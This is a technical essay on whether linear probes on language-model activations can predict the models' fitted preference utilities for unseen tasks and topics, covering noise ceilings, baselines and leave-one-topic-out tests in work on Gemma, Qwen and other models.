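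Even accurate predictions for held-out quantities would be no evidence that utilities can be predicted for a new good, because each good has its own a and b, and the researcher would first have to predict both from the new good's description.

### The noise ceiling

A predictor can also lose points because the utilities it is scored against contain errors. Suppose each fitted utility is a true utility, meaning the value the fit would settle on with unlimited answers, plus an independent error. The reliability of the fitted utilities is the share of their variance that comes from the true ones. A perfect predictor of the true utilities would correlate with the fitted ones at

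r = SD(true) / SD(fitted) = √reliability

If the measured utilities have a reliability of 0.9, even a perfect predictor of the true utilities would have a correlation of only √0.9, or about 0.95, with the measured ones. A correlation clearly above that would suggest leakage, because the predictor would have to be matching some of the measurement errors.

The simplest way to estimate reliability is to measure the utilities twice and correlate the results. Gilg and colleagues came close to this when they repeated the measurement on 200 tasks with the added instruction "You are a helpful assistant." The two sets correlated at 0.975, which implies a ceiling of about 0.99 on the correlation a predictor could reach. Mazeika and colleagues found correlations above 0.99 between utilities measured at different temperatures, although for GPT-4o changing the number of answers per question had a larger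 effect. Noise of this size can't explain why the Gemma probe reaches only about 0.87 on held-out tasks.

These estimates may be somewhat too high. If both measurements use the same pairs, their correlation doesn't reflect errors from the choice of pairs. A bias shared by both measurements, such as a reaction to a particular phrase in the question, also raises the correlation.

The ceiling is lower when the outcomes are more alike. Suppose the true utilities have a variance of 0.9 across a whole list but 0.225 within one domain, and the errors have a variance of 0.1 in both. The reliability within the domain is 0.225/0.325, or about 0.69, and the ceiling is about 0.83. A probe that scores 0.80 within that domain may be nearly perfect, so researchers should estimate the ceiling on the same outcomes they use for the score.

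### Choosing baselines

A very crude predictor might reach a correlation of 0.8 on unseen outcomes. The simplest baseline gives every outcome in a domain the same prediction, which is the average utility of the training outcomes in that domain. If differences between domains account for 60% of the variance in utility, this baseline reaches a correlation of about √0.6, or 0.77. A probe that scores 0.80 would then add very little to the baseline. The baseline can't be used when a whole domain is missing from the training data, because there is no average to predict from.

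A stronger baseline trains the same kind of linear predictor on the same utilities, but from a text encoder's representation of the description instead of the activations. Gilg and colleagues use Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a separate model that turns text into lists of numbers for tasks such as search. If a probe on the language model's activations predicts the utilities better, those activations contain usable information about the model's preferences that this encoder's representation lacks.

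This doesn't establish that the extra information is a representation of preference. The encoder might describe the tasks less well, in which case a better encoder would close the gap. Its features may also contain evaluative information, such as whether a request is harmful, as Gilg and colleagues acknowledge. Comparing the probe against several encoders would help. A tie would weaken the case that the probe has found something specific to the language model that made the choices, but the predictor would still be useful to a researcher who only wants to forecast choices and can use whichever features work best.

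Researchers can also use a second language model's fitted utilities as a baseline prediction for the first model. The second model must have compared the held-out outcomes, so this baseline can't by itself predict utilities for outcomes that no model has compared. But it shows how much of the ranking different language models share. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable language models have more similar utilities, so the baseline could be hard to beat for those models.

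The strength of a baseline that uses a second chooser's utilities depends heavily on which chooser is used. When Mazeika and colleagues had a language model imitate US politicians, the utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, but those for Sanders and Donald Trump at only 0.13. A researcher should therefore try several language models and report the best match. Gilg and colleagues use this kind of baseline to compare characters played by the same language model, but for the held-out tasks and topics they compare their probes only with the text encoder. They fitted utilities for both Gemma and Qwen, so they could also check how well each model's utilities predict the other's on any tasks the two share.

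## Predicting unseen outcomes from a model's activations

Before the work on language models' own choices, researchers tried to predict human judgements of wellbeing from text embeddings, the lists of numbers that a text encoder produces. They used ETHICS, a collection of moral judgements that includes about 23,000 pairs of short scenarios, each labelled to show which scenario is more pleasant. In one pair, someone buys a toothbrush whose bristles either feel soft or hurt their gums. The researchers looked for the single axis along which the embeddings of paired scenarios differed most, and used the labels only to decide which end was more pleasant.

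With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 encoder, this axis identified the more pleasant scenario in 73.7% of test pairs. BERT-large, an older language model, scored 74.6% after fine-tuning on the whole training set. An axis computed from individual scenarios instead of the differences within pairs reached at most 68.4%.

The labels record what a typical American would find pleasant, which can differ a lot from what a language model chooses. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier write-up of the project by Gilg and colleagues, reports that Gemma-3-27B strongly prefers mathematics tasks, though few people would call a competition mathematics problem pleasant. A good score on ETHICS is evidence that embeddings contain information about human wellbeing, but it does not show whether anything inside a language model predicts its own choices.

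### Probes on states of the world

Mazeika and colleagues trained probes directly on a language model's choices. They gave the model one outcome at a time, such as receiving a kayak, and recorded its activations. From these, a probe predicted the mean and variance of the outcome's utility, and they checked how often the predictions matched the model's choices in test pairs. Probes were more accurate at deeper layers and in larger models. In the largest models, the probe at the best layer was nearly as accurate as ordinary fitted utilities. They take this as evidence that language models represent utilities internally.

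The strength of that evidence depends on whether the test pairs contained outcomes missing from the probe's training data. The paper doesn't specify this, stating only that the probes used "the same preference data as before". The comparison with ordinary fitted utilities suggests that the data were split by pair, because those utilities exist only for outcomes in the training pairs. But the description would also fit a split by outcome.

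If the split was by pair, a probe could do well without finding any information about preference. Even Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest language model on the paper's list, has 896 activations at each position in the text, and 896 weights are enough to give 500 outcomes almost any set of utilities. If you replaced each outcome's activations with 896 random numbers, the probe could still learn to give the horse's numbers a high score and the asteroid's a low one, because both outcomes appear in many training pairs. It would then predict new pairs of outcomes it was trained on about as well as ordinary fitted utilities do.

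Training a probe on random numbers instead of activations would therefore be an easy control. If the test pairs contain only familiar outcomes, this probe should score close to one trained on activations. If both outcomes in every test pair are new, its accuracy should fall to 50%, and any accuracy above that from the probe trained on activations would have to come from information in the activations.

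A split by pair would also weaken the finding that accuracy rises with depth. Suppose the activations come from the last position of each one-line outcome. An early layer has combined little of the line at that position, so its activations may be nearly the same for every outcome that ends in a full stop. Deeper layers combine more of the text, which makes the outcomes easier to tell apart. This alone could make accuracy on familiar outcomes rise with depth.

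### Why probes might improve with scale

Critics can also explain the scale trend by noting that larger language models represent nearly everything better. A probe for the number of people an outcome affects, or for whether it involves money, would probably improve with scale too. On this view, Mazeika and colleagues would need to show that utility probes improve faster than probes for other properties. Larger models also have more layers and activations, so researchers have more probes to choose from.

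Defenders reply that there's no reason to expect utility probes to improve faster than other probes. If larger language models have better representations in general, their representations of value should improve too.

The reply is enough to defend the claim that a larger model's activations contain more of the information needed to predict its choices. It doesn't support the stronger claim that value systems emerge with scale, because a general improvement in representations would produce the same trend. Probes for a few descriptive properties of the same 500 outcomes would help distinguish these explanations. If those probes improved just as much with scale, the trend would be evidence about representations in general and very little evidence about values.

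The number of layers probably matters less. Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers and Llama-3.1-405B has 126. If every layer were equally good and chance moved each score by about one percentage point, the best of 126 layers would beat the best of 16 by less than one point on average. Errors also tend to be the same in neighbouring layers, which would shrink this advantage. Extra activations are a bigger concern if the split was by pair, because they make it easier to fit a separate utility to each outcome seen in training. They can also make overfitting worse, so they don't guarantee a better score on unseen outcomes.

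Noisy answers can also lower a probe's measured accuracy. Small language models may have fairly definite preferences that forced-choice questions measure badly. Suppose a probe matches 90% of the choices that reflect a preference, but half of the recorded choices are effectively coin flips. Its measured accuracy would be 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50%, or 70%, even though the activations were as informative as those of a model whose answers lacked this noise.

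It's better to compare each probe with the ordinary fitted utilities for the same language model, because noisy answers lower both scores. Mazeika and colleagues make this comparison and report that the gap between the two scores closes as models grow. Noise alone probably doesn't explain this, but it could be that larger models have better representations in general.

### Probes on 6,000 tasks

Gilg and colleagues provide much clearer evidence about unseen outcomes, because their training and test tasks are separate. Their outcomes are requests that a user might send to a chatbot. In the prompt given in the earlier write-up, the language model sees two tasks, has to name one, and then has to complete it. Its choice therefore has an immediate consequence, unlike a choice between hypothetical outcomes such as receiving a horse.

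The 6,000 tasks come from five public collections:

- WildChat, which contains real requests to ChatGPT
- Alpaca, a set of short instructions
- MATH, a set of competition problems
- BailBench, which contains mostly harmful requests that tend to provoke refusals
- STRESS-TEST, a set of prompts that put values in conflict

WildChat, Alpaca and MATH each supply about a quarter of the training tasks, STRESS-TEST about 15% and BailBench about 10%.

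To get the activations for a task, Gilg and colleagues send it to the language model on its own, as an ordinary user message. They record the activations at the marker that closes the user's turn, just before the reply begins. The message doesn't mention another task or a choice, so the probe can't compare two tasks directly. It has to score each task in isolation, and those scores have to work for comparisons with any other task.

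The researchers trained one probe for Gemma-3-27B and one for Qwen-3.5-122B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. On held-out tasks, the predicted utilities correlated with the fitted ones at about 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen, so the probes account for about 75% and 89% of the variance in the fitted utilities.

Qwen's higher score looks like another effect of scale, but the comparison is hard to interpret. Qwen has 122 billion parameters but uses only about 10 billion of them for each token, while Gemma uses all 27 billion of its parameters. Qwen's preferences also differ from Gemma's and may be easier to predict.

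### Which tasks each score covers

Different parts of the paper give different scores for the same language model, and they don't all use the same tasks.

| Measurement | Language model | Pearson r | Tasks scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | Gemma-3-27B | 0.867 | 1,000 or 4,000 |
| Main result | Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.943 | 1,000 or 4,000 |
| Choice of ridge penalty, layer 32 | Gemma-3-27B | 0.862–0.870 | 1,000 validation tasks |
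| Layer sweep, best layer | Gemma-3-27B | 0.835 | Number not stated |
| Earlier write-up | Gemma-3-27B | 0.86 | 2,000 |
| Earlier write-up | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.915 | Number not stated |

For the main result, the methods section describes a test set of 1,000 tasks, but the appendix that reports the scores describes a held-out pool of 4,000. The discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion, because the 95% interval for Gemma's score of 0.867 would be about 0.85 to 0.88 with 1,000 tasks and 0.86 to 0.87 with 4,000.

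The layer sweep is harder to reconcile with the main result of 0.867. It gives 0.825 at layer 32 and the end of the user's turn, and sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference. The sweep probably used a different set of tasks for training or testing. It's still useful for comparing layers, but not for estimating how well the final probe performs.

*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* describes a larger experiment on Gemma with tasks from the same five collections. It trained the probe on 10,000 tasks, then measured utilities for 4,000 new tasks in a second round of comparisons. Half of the new tasks served to choose the ridge penalty and the other half to test the probe, which reached 0.86. The later probe did just as well with 4,000 training tasks, so a shortage of training tasks probably isn't what limits it. (The two experiments also differ in layer and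 text position, so this isn't a clean test of training size.)

Utilities from three repeat runs of the earlier experiment correlated at 0.94 with the original ones. This lowers the estimated noise ceiling to about 0.97, but the predictions still fall clearly below it. Some of the remaining error may come from information about preference that a weighted sum can't extract, or that the activations at this position don't contain.

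The earlier experiment also applied the method to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and reached 0.915. The probe did worse on safety-related topics, and the write-up suggests that refusals had distorted the fitted utilities. GPT-OSS refused about 35% of the time on harmful requests and 34% on security and legal tasks. If a model refuses both tasks in a pair, its answer is weak evidence of which one it prefers.

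### From correlation to choices

A correlation of 0.867 still leaves a typical error of about half a standard deviation of the fitted utilities. For Qwen, the typical error is about a third. If utilities and errors are roughly normal, we can calculate how often each probe would rank two unseen tasks in the same order as their fitted utilities.

| Gap between the fitted utilities | Gemma probe | Qwen probe |
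|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation | 89% | 98% |
| A quarter of a standard deviation | 62% | 69% |
| Two tasks chosen at random | 83% | 89% |

The last row uses the formula 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, with the angle in radians. Its figures are estimates, not reported results, and they could be somewhat off because the utilities may not be normally distributed. For example, harmful requests could form a separate cluster at the low end. The probes should still separate high-utility tasks from low-utility ones quite reliably, but they should be much less useful for ranking two tasks with similar utilities.

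The earlier write-up reports a measured pairwise accuracy of 77% for Gemma, lower than the 83% expected from its correlation of 0.86. There are two likely reasons for the gap. Pairwise accuracy compares the probe's predictions with actual choices, which don't always follow the fitted utilities. The pairs were also chosen adaptively, so many were probably close in utility.

Even the fitted utilities for the new tasks matched only about 87% of the choices, which the write-up treats as a cap on the probe's accuracy. The probe covers 27 of the 37 percentage points between guessing and that cap. This comparison probably understates the probe's relative performance a little, because the fitted utilities appear to be scored on choices that were used to fit them, with only about 15 comparisons per task, while the probe's predictions used none of those choices.

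The 77% also can't be compared directly with GPT-4o's 92.0% on held-out pairs, because Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-4o on random pairs, which are easier, and every outcome in them already had a utility. Gilg and colleagues show pairwise accuracy for the later probes on Gemma and Qwen in a chart but don't state the values.

### Where in the network the information is

Gilg and colleagues trained probes at 20 of Gemma's 62 layers. The correlation is already about 0.6 at layer 2. It rises smoothly through the first half of the network, levels off between layers 26 and 35, then declines slowly.

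The probe at layer 2 explains about 36% of the variance, which shows how much a simple predictor can achieve. Two layers allow very little processing, so the probe probably relies on particular words and a rough sense of the subject. The score rises considerably in later layers, but without a sudden jump at any layer.

The best layer is about halfway through Gemma and GPT-OSS-120B, but in Qwen it is layer 38 of 48. Accuracy declines in Gemma's later layers, whereas the accuracy of Mazeika and colleagues' probes kept improving with depth. The final layers of a language model prepare the next word, so they may keep less information about the task as a whole.

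From about layer 26 to the end of Gemma, the probes also use similar directions in the activations. A probe trained at one of these layers predicts well at another without retraining. Probes from early layers transfer poorly to late ones, so the correlation of 0.6 at early layers seems to come from different features.

The position in the text matters less, provided that it comes after the whole task. A language model like Gemma processes text from left to right, so the activations at the third word of a task can't depend on the fourth. Gilg and colleagues compared three positions between the end of the task and the start of the reply, and Gemma's scores differed by at most 0.01. Averaging the activations over all the words of the task did noticeably worse, probably because most of those words come before the end. For Qwen, the last position before the reply did slightly better than the end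 of the user's turn. Gilg and colleagues report in the appendix on position that they used that last position for Qwen, but in another appendix they describe the Qwen probe as reading the end of the turn.

### How much of the score is specific to the probe

Both probes beat the text-encoder baseline on held-out tasks, in correlation and in pairwise accuracy. Gilg and colleagues plot the size of the advantage but don't state the numbers.

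This comparison depends heavily on the choice of encoder. The earlier write-up used all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which has 22 million parameters. A reader objected that this was an unfair baseline for a 27-billion-parameter language model and suggested Qwen3-Embedding-8B. That encoder did much better, almost matching a probe on the version of Gemma that Google had not yet trained as an assistant. The paper uses this stronger encoder, which makes its result more convincing. But Gemma is more than three times the encoder's size, and part of its advantage may come from understanding the tasks better.

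Success on held-out tasks also doesn't identify a single internal quantity as the utility. Gilg and colleagues removed the Gemma probe's direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this several times. The correlation on held-out tasks from the same mix barely fell, so the activations must contain several different signals that predict utility about equally well. Some of these could be fairly indirect, such as the subject of a task or its resemblance to requests that Gemma usually refuses.

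The weights also depend on which tasks the researchers included. When Gilg and colleagues removed one collection at a time and retrained the Gemma probe, the cosine similarity between the old and new weights ranged from 0.705 to 0.959. This measure is 1 if two sets of weights point in the same direction and close to 0 if they're unrelated. Removing Alpaca changed the weights most and removing BailBench changed them least, although BailBench also contributed the fewest tasks. They compared only the weights and the refitted utilities. Scoring each retrained probe on the collection it hadn't seen would have tested whether it still worked on requests from a new source.

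### From tasks to states of the world

These results are strong evidence that activations can predict a language model's utilities for unseen tasks of a familiar kind. It's less clear how well activations would predict utilities for unseen states of the world, such as a new policy or a natural disaster.

Preferences between tasks may be easier to predict from activations than preferences between events. When a language model reaches the end of a user's request, it's about to respond, so its activations probably contain information about whether it will refuse and what kind of answer it will write. Both could help predict whether it would choose the task. A message that says only that an asteroid has struck the Earth contains no request to accept or refuse. The activations might still contain an evaluation of how bad the event is, but the results on tasks don't show that they do.

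Zhou and Ackerman studied states of the world, but they held out pairs of outcomes rather than individual outcomes, so their accuracies are for outcomes that also appeared in the fitting data. Outside researchers can't train a probe on some of the models they tested, such as GPT-5.4 mini, because OpenAI doesn't release the model's activations. They could still use a text encoder to predict that model's utilities for unseen outcomes.

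Mazeika and colleagues' open-weight models are better suited to a direct test, but holding out 100 of the 500 outcomes would leave only 400 for training, a tenth of the number Gilg and colleagues used. A poor score would therefore be hard to interpret, because the small training set might have caused it. A researcher could check this by training a task probe on 400 tasks and seeing how far its score fell.

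## Predicting choices in a domain left out of the fit

If a probe's training data includes algebra problems, it may score a new algebra problem roughly right just from features common to algebra problems. Leave-one-topic-out testing prevents this by training the probe only on tasks from other topics, then testing it on the topic left out.

Gilg and colleagues held out each of 14 topics in turn, including mathematics, coding, fiction, persuasive writing and harmful requests. The test tasks came from a separate pool, so neither the tasks nor their topic appeared in that round's training data. The researchers then combined the predictions from all 14 rounds and computed a single correlation between those predictions and the fitted utilities.

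| Probe | r, familiar topics | r, held-out topics | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.867 | 0.834 | 25%, rising to 30% |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.943 | 0.872 | 11%, rising to 24% |

Both probes still work quite well on topics missing from their training data. The estimated share of random pairs that the probe orders correctly falls from 83% to 81% for Gemma and from 89% to 84% for Qwen. Qwen's probe loses more, halving its lead, so its very high score on familiar topics probably depends more than Gemma's on information about those particular topics.

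The smaller training set probably isn't why the scores fall when a topic is left out. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* describes a similar test on Gemma with 10,000 training tasks and 12 topics. The correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.82, about as much as in the later experiment with 4,000 training tasks.

### Comparing the probe with other predictors

Gilg and colleagues found that the probe outperforms the text-encoder baseline by a wider margin on new topics. This held for both language models, in correlation and in pairwise accuracy.

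A likely reason is that developers train text encoders largely for search, which rewards giving similar representations to texts on the same subject. This similarity helps predict utilities when the training data include the topic, because a new task will resemble others with known utilities, but it helps much less when the whole topic is missing. The wider gap therefore suggests that the language models' activations contain something that varies with utility in much the same way across topics, and that the encoder's representation contains less of it.

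The earlier write-up also reports results for two other predictors of Gemma's utilities on held-out topics. A probe on pre-trained Gemma, before Google trained it as an assistant, reached a correlation of 0.63, and a linear predictor on the small text encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 reached 0.35. These predictors explain about 40% and 12% of the variance, compared with 67% for the probe on the assistant version.

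The stronger Qwen3 encoder nearly matched pre-trained Gemma, so it is probably fairer to compare 0.82 with a score a little below 0.63 than with 0.35. The gap is still large on that comparison.

It's less clear why the assistant version does so much better than the pre-trained one. The difference was largest for harmful requests, security and legal tasks, sensitive creative writing, mathematics and coding, all areas that developers focus on when training an assistant. This training may have given Gemma a more general internal signal of which tasks it will choose. It may also have led Gemma to gather information about the whole request at the marker where the assistant's turn begins. The assistant probe reads activations at that marker, while the pre-trained probe reads them at the last token of the prompt. In a reply to a reader, the author accepted that better use of the marker could explain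 such a difference.

### What a pooled correlation can hide

Gilg and colleagues report one correlation for all held-out topics together. A predictor can get a high pooled correlation by placing whole topics correctly, with mathematics high and harmful requests low, or by ranking the tasks within each topic correctly.

Suppose a share B of the variance in utility comes from differences between topic averages and the rest comes from differences within topics. Let ρ_m be the correlation between predicted and actual topic averages, weighted by topic size, and ρ_w the correlation within topics. If both parts of the prediction are well scaled, the pooled correlation r satisfies

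r² = B ρ_m² + (1 − B) ρ_w²

A predictor that gets only the topic averages right has ρ_m = 1 and ρ_w = 0, so it scores √0.6, or about 0.77, when B is 60%. That is close to the Gemma probe's 0.834, although this predictor would be useless for predicting choices between two mathematics problems.

The paper doesn't report B for these tasks, so the probe's skill within topics could be anywhere in a wide range. If the probe predicts topic averages perfectly, a pooled score of 0.834 would need a correlation within topics of 0.49 when B is 60%, or 0.75 when B is 30%. A probe that ranks tasks perfectly within every topic could also get the same score with a correlation of 0.70 between predicted and actual topic averages, if B is 60%.

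The correlation within topics could also fall more than the pooled score does. If B is 60% and the Gemma probe gets the topic averages right in both tests, its correlation within topics falls from 0.62 to 0.49 when the topic is new. Under the same assumptions, Qwen's falls from 0.85 to 0.63. These figures are illustrations, not estimates, but the small drop in Gemma's pooled score, from 0.867 to 0.834, doesn't by itself establish that the probe ranks tasks in a new topic nearly as well as in a familiar one.

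Getting the average of an unseen topic right is still an achievement, because the probe has no examples of the topic to average. The average of its training tasks is also slightly misleading, since it falls when a well-liked topic is left out and rises when a disliked one is. With equally large topics and B at 60%, a predictor that gave every test task this training average would have a pooled correlation of −0.77. These shifts are small enough that they hardly affect a probe with real information, but they mean the training average can't explain a high score.

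A pooled score can also make the result look more certain than it is. Gilg and colleagues calculate the confidence interval for r from the number of tasks, and it is narrow because there are thousands. But the tasks come from only 14 topics, and tasks within a topic tend to share the same errors. The interval describes how much r might change with other tasks from these topics, but r could change considerably more with a different list of topics.

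### Scores for each topic

The simplest improvement would be to report the correlation separately for each held-out topic. Gilg and colleagues compute something close to this in another experiment, where they repeatedly remove the probe's direction from the activations and average the correlations over 13 held-out topics. They show the values only in a chart, and the text doesn't give correlations for individual topics.

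An average topic in a test pool of 4,000 tasks has about 286 tasks, so a within-topic correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.41 to 0.58, and smaller topics would have wider intervals. A within-topic correlation can also be low because the topic's utilities barely differ. If Gemma's utilities for nearly all harmful requests are about equally low, a probe could predict each utility quite closely and still rank the requests badly.

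Even a high correlation within every topic wouldn't guarantee good predictions, because Pearson r ignores the level and spread of the predicted utilities. To check both, a researcher can fit a straight line to the tasks in each held-out topic:

fitted utility = a + b × predicted utility

If the probe is well calibrated for that topic, the offset a is close to 0 and the slope b is close to 1. An offset of −0.5 with a slope of 1 means the probe scores the whole topic half a unit too high, so it predicts too often that the model will choose the topic's tasks over tasks from other topics.

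A slope of 2 means the real differences between tasks are twice as large as the predicted ones. If the probe predicts a gap of 0.5 between two tasks and each has a variance of 0.5, the Thurstonian formula gives the preferred task a 69% chance of being chosen. With the true gap of 1.0, the chance is 84%. The probe would correctly identify the preferred task but understate how often the language model chooses it. The paper's text doesn't report offsets or slopes for the held-out topics either.

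In the earlier experiment on GPT-OSS-120B, the probe oddly predicted safety-related topics better when they were left out of its training data than when they were included. The earlier write-up again suggests that refusals are the cause, since they would have made these topics noisy training data. But refusals also distort the utilities used to test the probe, so a good score on these topics doesn't necessarily mean that the probe predicts what GPT-OSS would choose if it didn't refuse.

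### How new a held-out topic is

The difficulty of a leave-one-topic-out test depends on where researchers draw the boundaries between topics. Gilg and colleagues had a language model propose categories from a sample of tasks. They then ran two audits of 300 tasks each, in which OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and Google's Gemini-3-Flash classified the tasks independently. They inspected every disagreement and a random sample of the rest, and used what they found to improve the instructions. Finally, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the whole collection.

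Claude's labels were checked against Gemini's. On 2,822 tasks with labels that both classifiers used, the main labels agreed 88.2% of the time. This agreement is reasonable, but it excludes tasks with labels that only one classifier used, which may well be harder to classify. The classifiers could also agree on an arbitrary boundary.

Disagreement over labels matters because a mislabeled task ends up on the wrong side of the split. If 12% of the 500 tasks in a topic carry another label, 60 of them stay in the training data when the researchers leave that topic out. That could be enough for a probe to learn roughly where the topic belongs on the scale.

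Some overlap between topics would remain even if every label were correct. One task in the coding topic begins with the definition of coprime integers, and one in mathematics asks about colliding steel balls. Several topics also describe a type of request more than a subject. A dialogue about global warming counts as fiction, while a question about the effect of rising seas on coasts counts as a knowledge question, so leaving out fiction removes stories from the training data but not their subjects.

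Of the 14 topics, one holds tasks that fit nowhere else and another holds leftover tasks from the STRESS-TEST collection. Neither is a subject, and Gilg and colleagues drop both when they compare preferences by topic.

Of all the topics, the safety-related ones are probably the most useful for predicting one another. When harmful requests are left out, the training data still contain security and legal tasks, attempts to manipulate the model and sensitive creative writing. A probe could learn from these that requests the model is likely to refuse have low utility, and score harmful requests low for the same reason. Leaving out all these topics together would be a much harder test and would better show whether the probe works on unfamiliar subjects.

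The five source collections create a similar problem, because they differ in style as well as subject. Gilg and colleagues suggest that Gemma already values most Alpaca tasks highly. If so, a probe could give a task from a new topic a high score just because it reads like one of Alpaca's short instructions. Since Alpaca and WildChat cover many topics, their styles remain in the training data whichever topic is left out.

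Leaving out mathematics, by contrast, removes most of the MATH collection and its distinctive notation, because nearly all of its problems presumably belong to that topic. The rounds of the test therefore vary a lot in difficulty, which is another reason to report them separately. Researchers could also subtract each collection's average from both the predicted and fitted utilities before computing the correlation. Any remaining correlation couldn't come from recognising the collection.

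### From harmless words to sensitive groups

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Llamas Really Think?*, tested whether language models that decline to compare nationalities or religions still represent one group more favourably than another. They trained linear probes on harmless comparisons and then applied them to sensitive ones.

They used 13 open language models with 6 to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt showed two words or phrases and asked which was more positive. The probe used the activations at each word, h_x and h_y, in a Bradley–Terry model, which is like the Thurstonian model but with a logistic curve:

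P(x ≻ y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · (h_x − h_y)))

The weights w are the same for every pair, so researchers can train them on one set of words and apply them to another. The three harmless training sets were 50 moral and 50 immoral actions, 150 positive and 150 negative emotions, and 500 pairs of whole numbers between −1,000 and 1,000, with the larger number counting as more positive. Seven of the language models answered coherently enough for the researchers to train probes on their answers. For the other six, the researchers trained the probes on their own division into positive and negative.

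To validate the transfer, Tang and colleagues trained a probe on one harmless set and tested it on another, for all six combinations. The probe reached 93% accuracy. WEAT, an older test that measures how close a word's representation is to a set of positive words and a set of negative ones, reached 91%, and a third method reached 90%. All three did well, which suggests that the transfer is fairly easy. Moral actions and happy emotions are both plainly positive, and the question also suits numbers, since "positive" has a literal meaning for them. About half of all random pairs from that range contain one positive and one negative number, so the signs are enough to answer the question for those pairs.

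They then applied the probes to countries, political ideologies, religious branches, and careers with "male" or "female" in front. Averaged over the three training sets, the probes for Mistral-7B scored the European country higher in 65.6% of comparisons with an African one. The European country scored higher in most comparisons for 10 of the 13 language models. One sentence in the paper has this reversed, but the abstract and the results table both show higher scores for Europe. The largest differences were in politics, where the probes for 12 of the 13 language models scored left-wing ideologies higher than right-wing ones.

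These percentages don't measure accuracy, because the researchers chose comparisons that language models tend to refuse and so had no answers to check the predictions against. The 93% is evidence that the weights transfer from one harmless set to another, but it can't show that they predict which of two countries Mistral would choose if it answered. African and European countries differ in many ways that affect a language model's activations, including how often they appear in its training text, so almost any weighted sum of activations would favour one group to some extent, even if the sum had nothing to do with preference.

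The significance tests don't solve this problem. Tang and colleagues test whether each percentage differs from 50%, using a method that treats the comparisons as independent. Their 57 Eastern and 138 Western countries form 7,866 pairs, which would give a margin of error of about one percentage point if they were independent. But an unusual score for one country affects every pair that includes it, so the real margin is considerably wider.

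One comparison provides some indirect support. The researchers tested GPT-J, an older language model, and a version further trained on posts from 4chan's far-right politics board. The probes favoured the left-wing ideology in 71.3% of comparisons for the original model and 44.7% for the further-trained version. A drop is what one would expect if the probes measured a political attitude, but the further training could also have changed how the model represents political words without changing what it would choose.

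The probes also differ from those on Gemma and Qwen, which score each task without any mention of a choice. In the word study, the question comes before the words, so the activations at both words can already reflect a judgement of how positive they are. The activations at the second word can also depend on the first. A word's score may therefore change with its position and the word beside it, so the scores aren't fixed utilities.

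### Testing new domains of world states

Leave-one-topic-out testing on tasks provides better evidence of transfer, because Gemma and Qwen made choices in every held-out topic. Neither Mazeika and colleagues nor Zhou and Ackerman report a comparable test for states of the world. Both studies use forced choices that produce usable answers even on sensitive subjects, so the check missing from the word study is now possible.

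Zhou and Ackerman's four domains would be a convenient place to start. Leaving out policies would be more informative than leaving out religions, animals or countries, because a probe could do well on those three just by giving higher scores to larger numbers of lives. The 500 outcomes in "Utility Engineering" cover more subjects, from pets to asteroid strikes, but leaving out a whole subject would shrink an already small training set.

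## One scale across domains or a scale for each

A probe that ranks the tasks in a new topic correctly can still place the whole topic too high or too low. How much this matters depends on how the utilities of different domains relate to each other.

The table lists three models of that relationship. In each, u is the utility that explains the language model's choices, and g is the score a single probe gives an outcome.

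| Model | Utility in domain d | Numbers to fit for Gemma with 14 topics | What a new domain requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common scale | u = g | 5,377 | Descriptions of the outcomes |
| Shared ordering | u = a_d + b_d·g, with b_d above zero | 5,403 | A few comparisons with other domains |
| Unrelated scales | u = g_d, from a separate probe | 75,278 | Enough choices to train a new probe |

With 14 topics, a shared ordering requires one probe plus 13 offsets and 13 units, while unrelated scales require 14 probes. For example, the ordering is shared if a probe ranks policies correctly but scores each one 2 points too high. In that case, a_d = −2 and b_d = 1 for policies, and a researcher who knew those two numbers could correct every policy prediction.

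A common scale differs from a shared ordering only when a rule computes the scores. An ordinary Thurstonian fit gives each outcome its own free utility, which absorbs any offset or unit, so the researcher can only test whether one list of utilities reproduces the choices between domains. That test doesn't show whether the same activations predict choices in each domain. A language model could choose consistently across all domains even if the activations that predict its choices among gifts were quite different from those that predict its choices among policies.

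### What choices within a domain leave open

Suppose a researcher asks a language model to choose between the horse and the parrot, and between the carbon tax and the rise in interest rates, but never between a gift and a policy. The model picks the horse over the parrot and the carbon tax over the rate rise, each 84% of the time. If each outcome's utility has a variance of 0.5, the Thurstonian formula fits both results when the horse's mean utility is 1 unit above the parrot's and the carbon tax's is 1 unit above the rate rise's.

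These answers don't determine where the policies are on the scale relative to the gifts. If the parrot is at 0 and the horse at 1, the policies could be at 0 and 1 or at 5 and 6, so the offset between the domains is free. If the variances are also free, the unit is too, because doubling the policies' means and standard deviations leaves the 84% unchanged. Fixing every standard deviation at 1 would set the unit, but that requires assuming that the language model's answers are equally noisy in both domains.

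Comparisons between gifts and policies can determine both numbers. Suppose the language model picks the horse over the carbon tax 69% of the time. If the units are equal, the carbon tax has a utility of 0.5 and the rate rise has a utility of −0.5. If the policy unit is doubled, their utilities are about 0.21 and −1.79. The two versions predict different choices for the remaining pairs.

| Choice | Equal units | Policy unit doubled |
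|---|---|---|
| Horse over carbon tax (sets the offset) | 69% | 69% |
| Horse over rate rise | 93% | 96% |
| Parrot over carbon tax | 31% | 45% |
| Parrot over rate rise | 69% | 87% |

The researcher can choose between the versions by held-out likelihood, the probability each gives to answers left out of the fit. If the language model picks the parrot over the carbon tax 9 times out of 20 and over the rate rise 17 times out of 20, those answers are about nine times as probable with the doubled unit as without it. Pairwise accuracy would be the same for both versions, because both predict that the language model will usually pick the carbon tax over the parrot and the parrot over the rate rise.

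Zhou and Ackerman fit each domain separately, so their fits don't determine these offsets and units. In the writing competition, they took the high-ranked and low-ranked incentives from the same domain, so they never had to compare two scales. The high accuracy on held-out pairs is compatible with all three models. Linking the four domains for one language model would require only three offsets and three units, and a few hundred questions across domains would probably be enough to estimate them.

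### Comparing the three models on unseen outcomes

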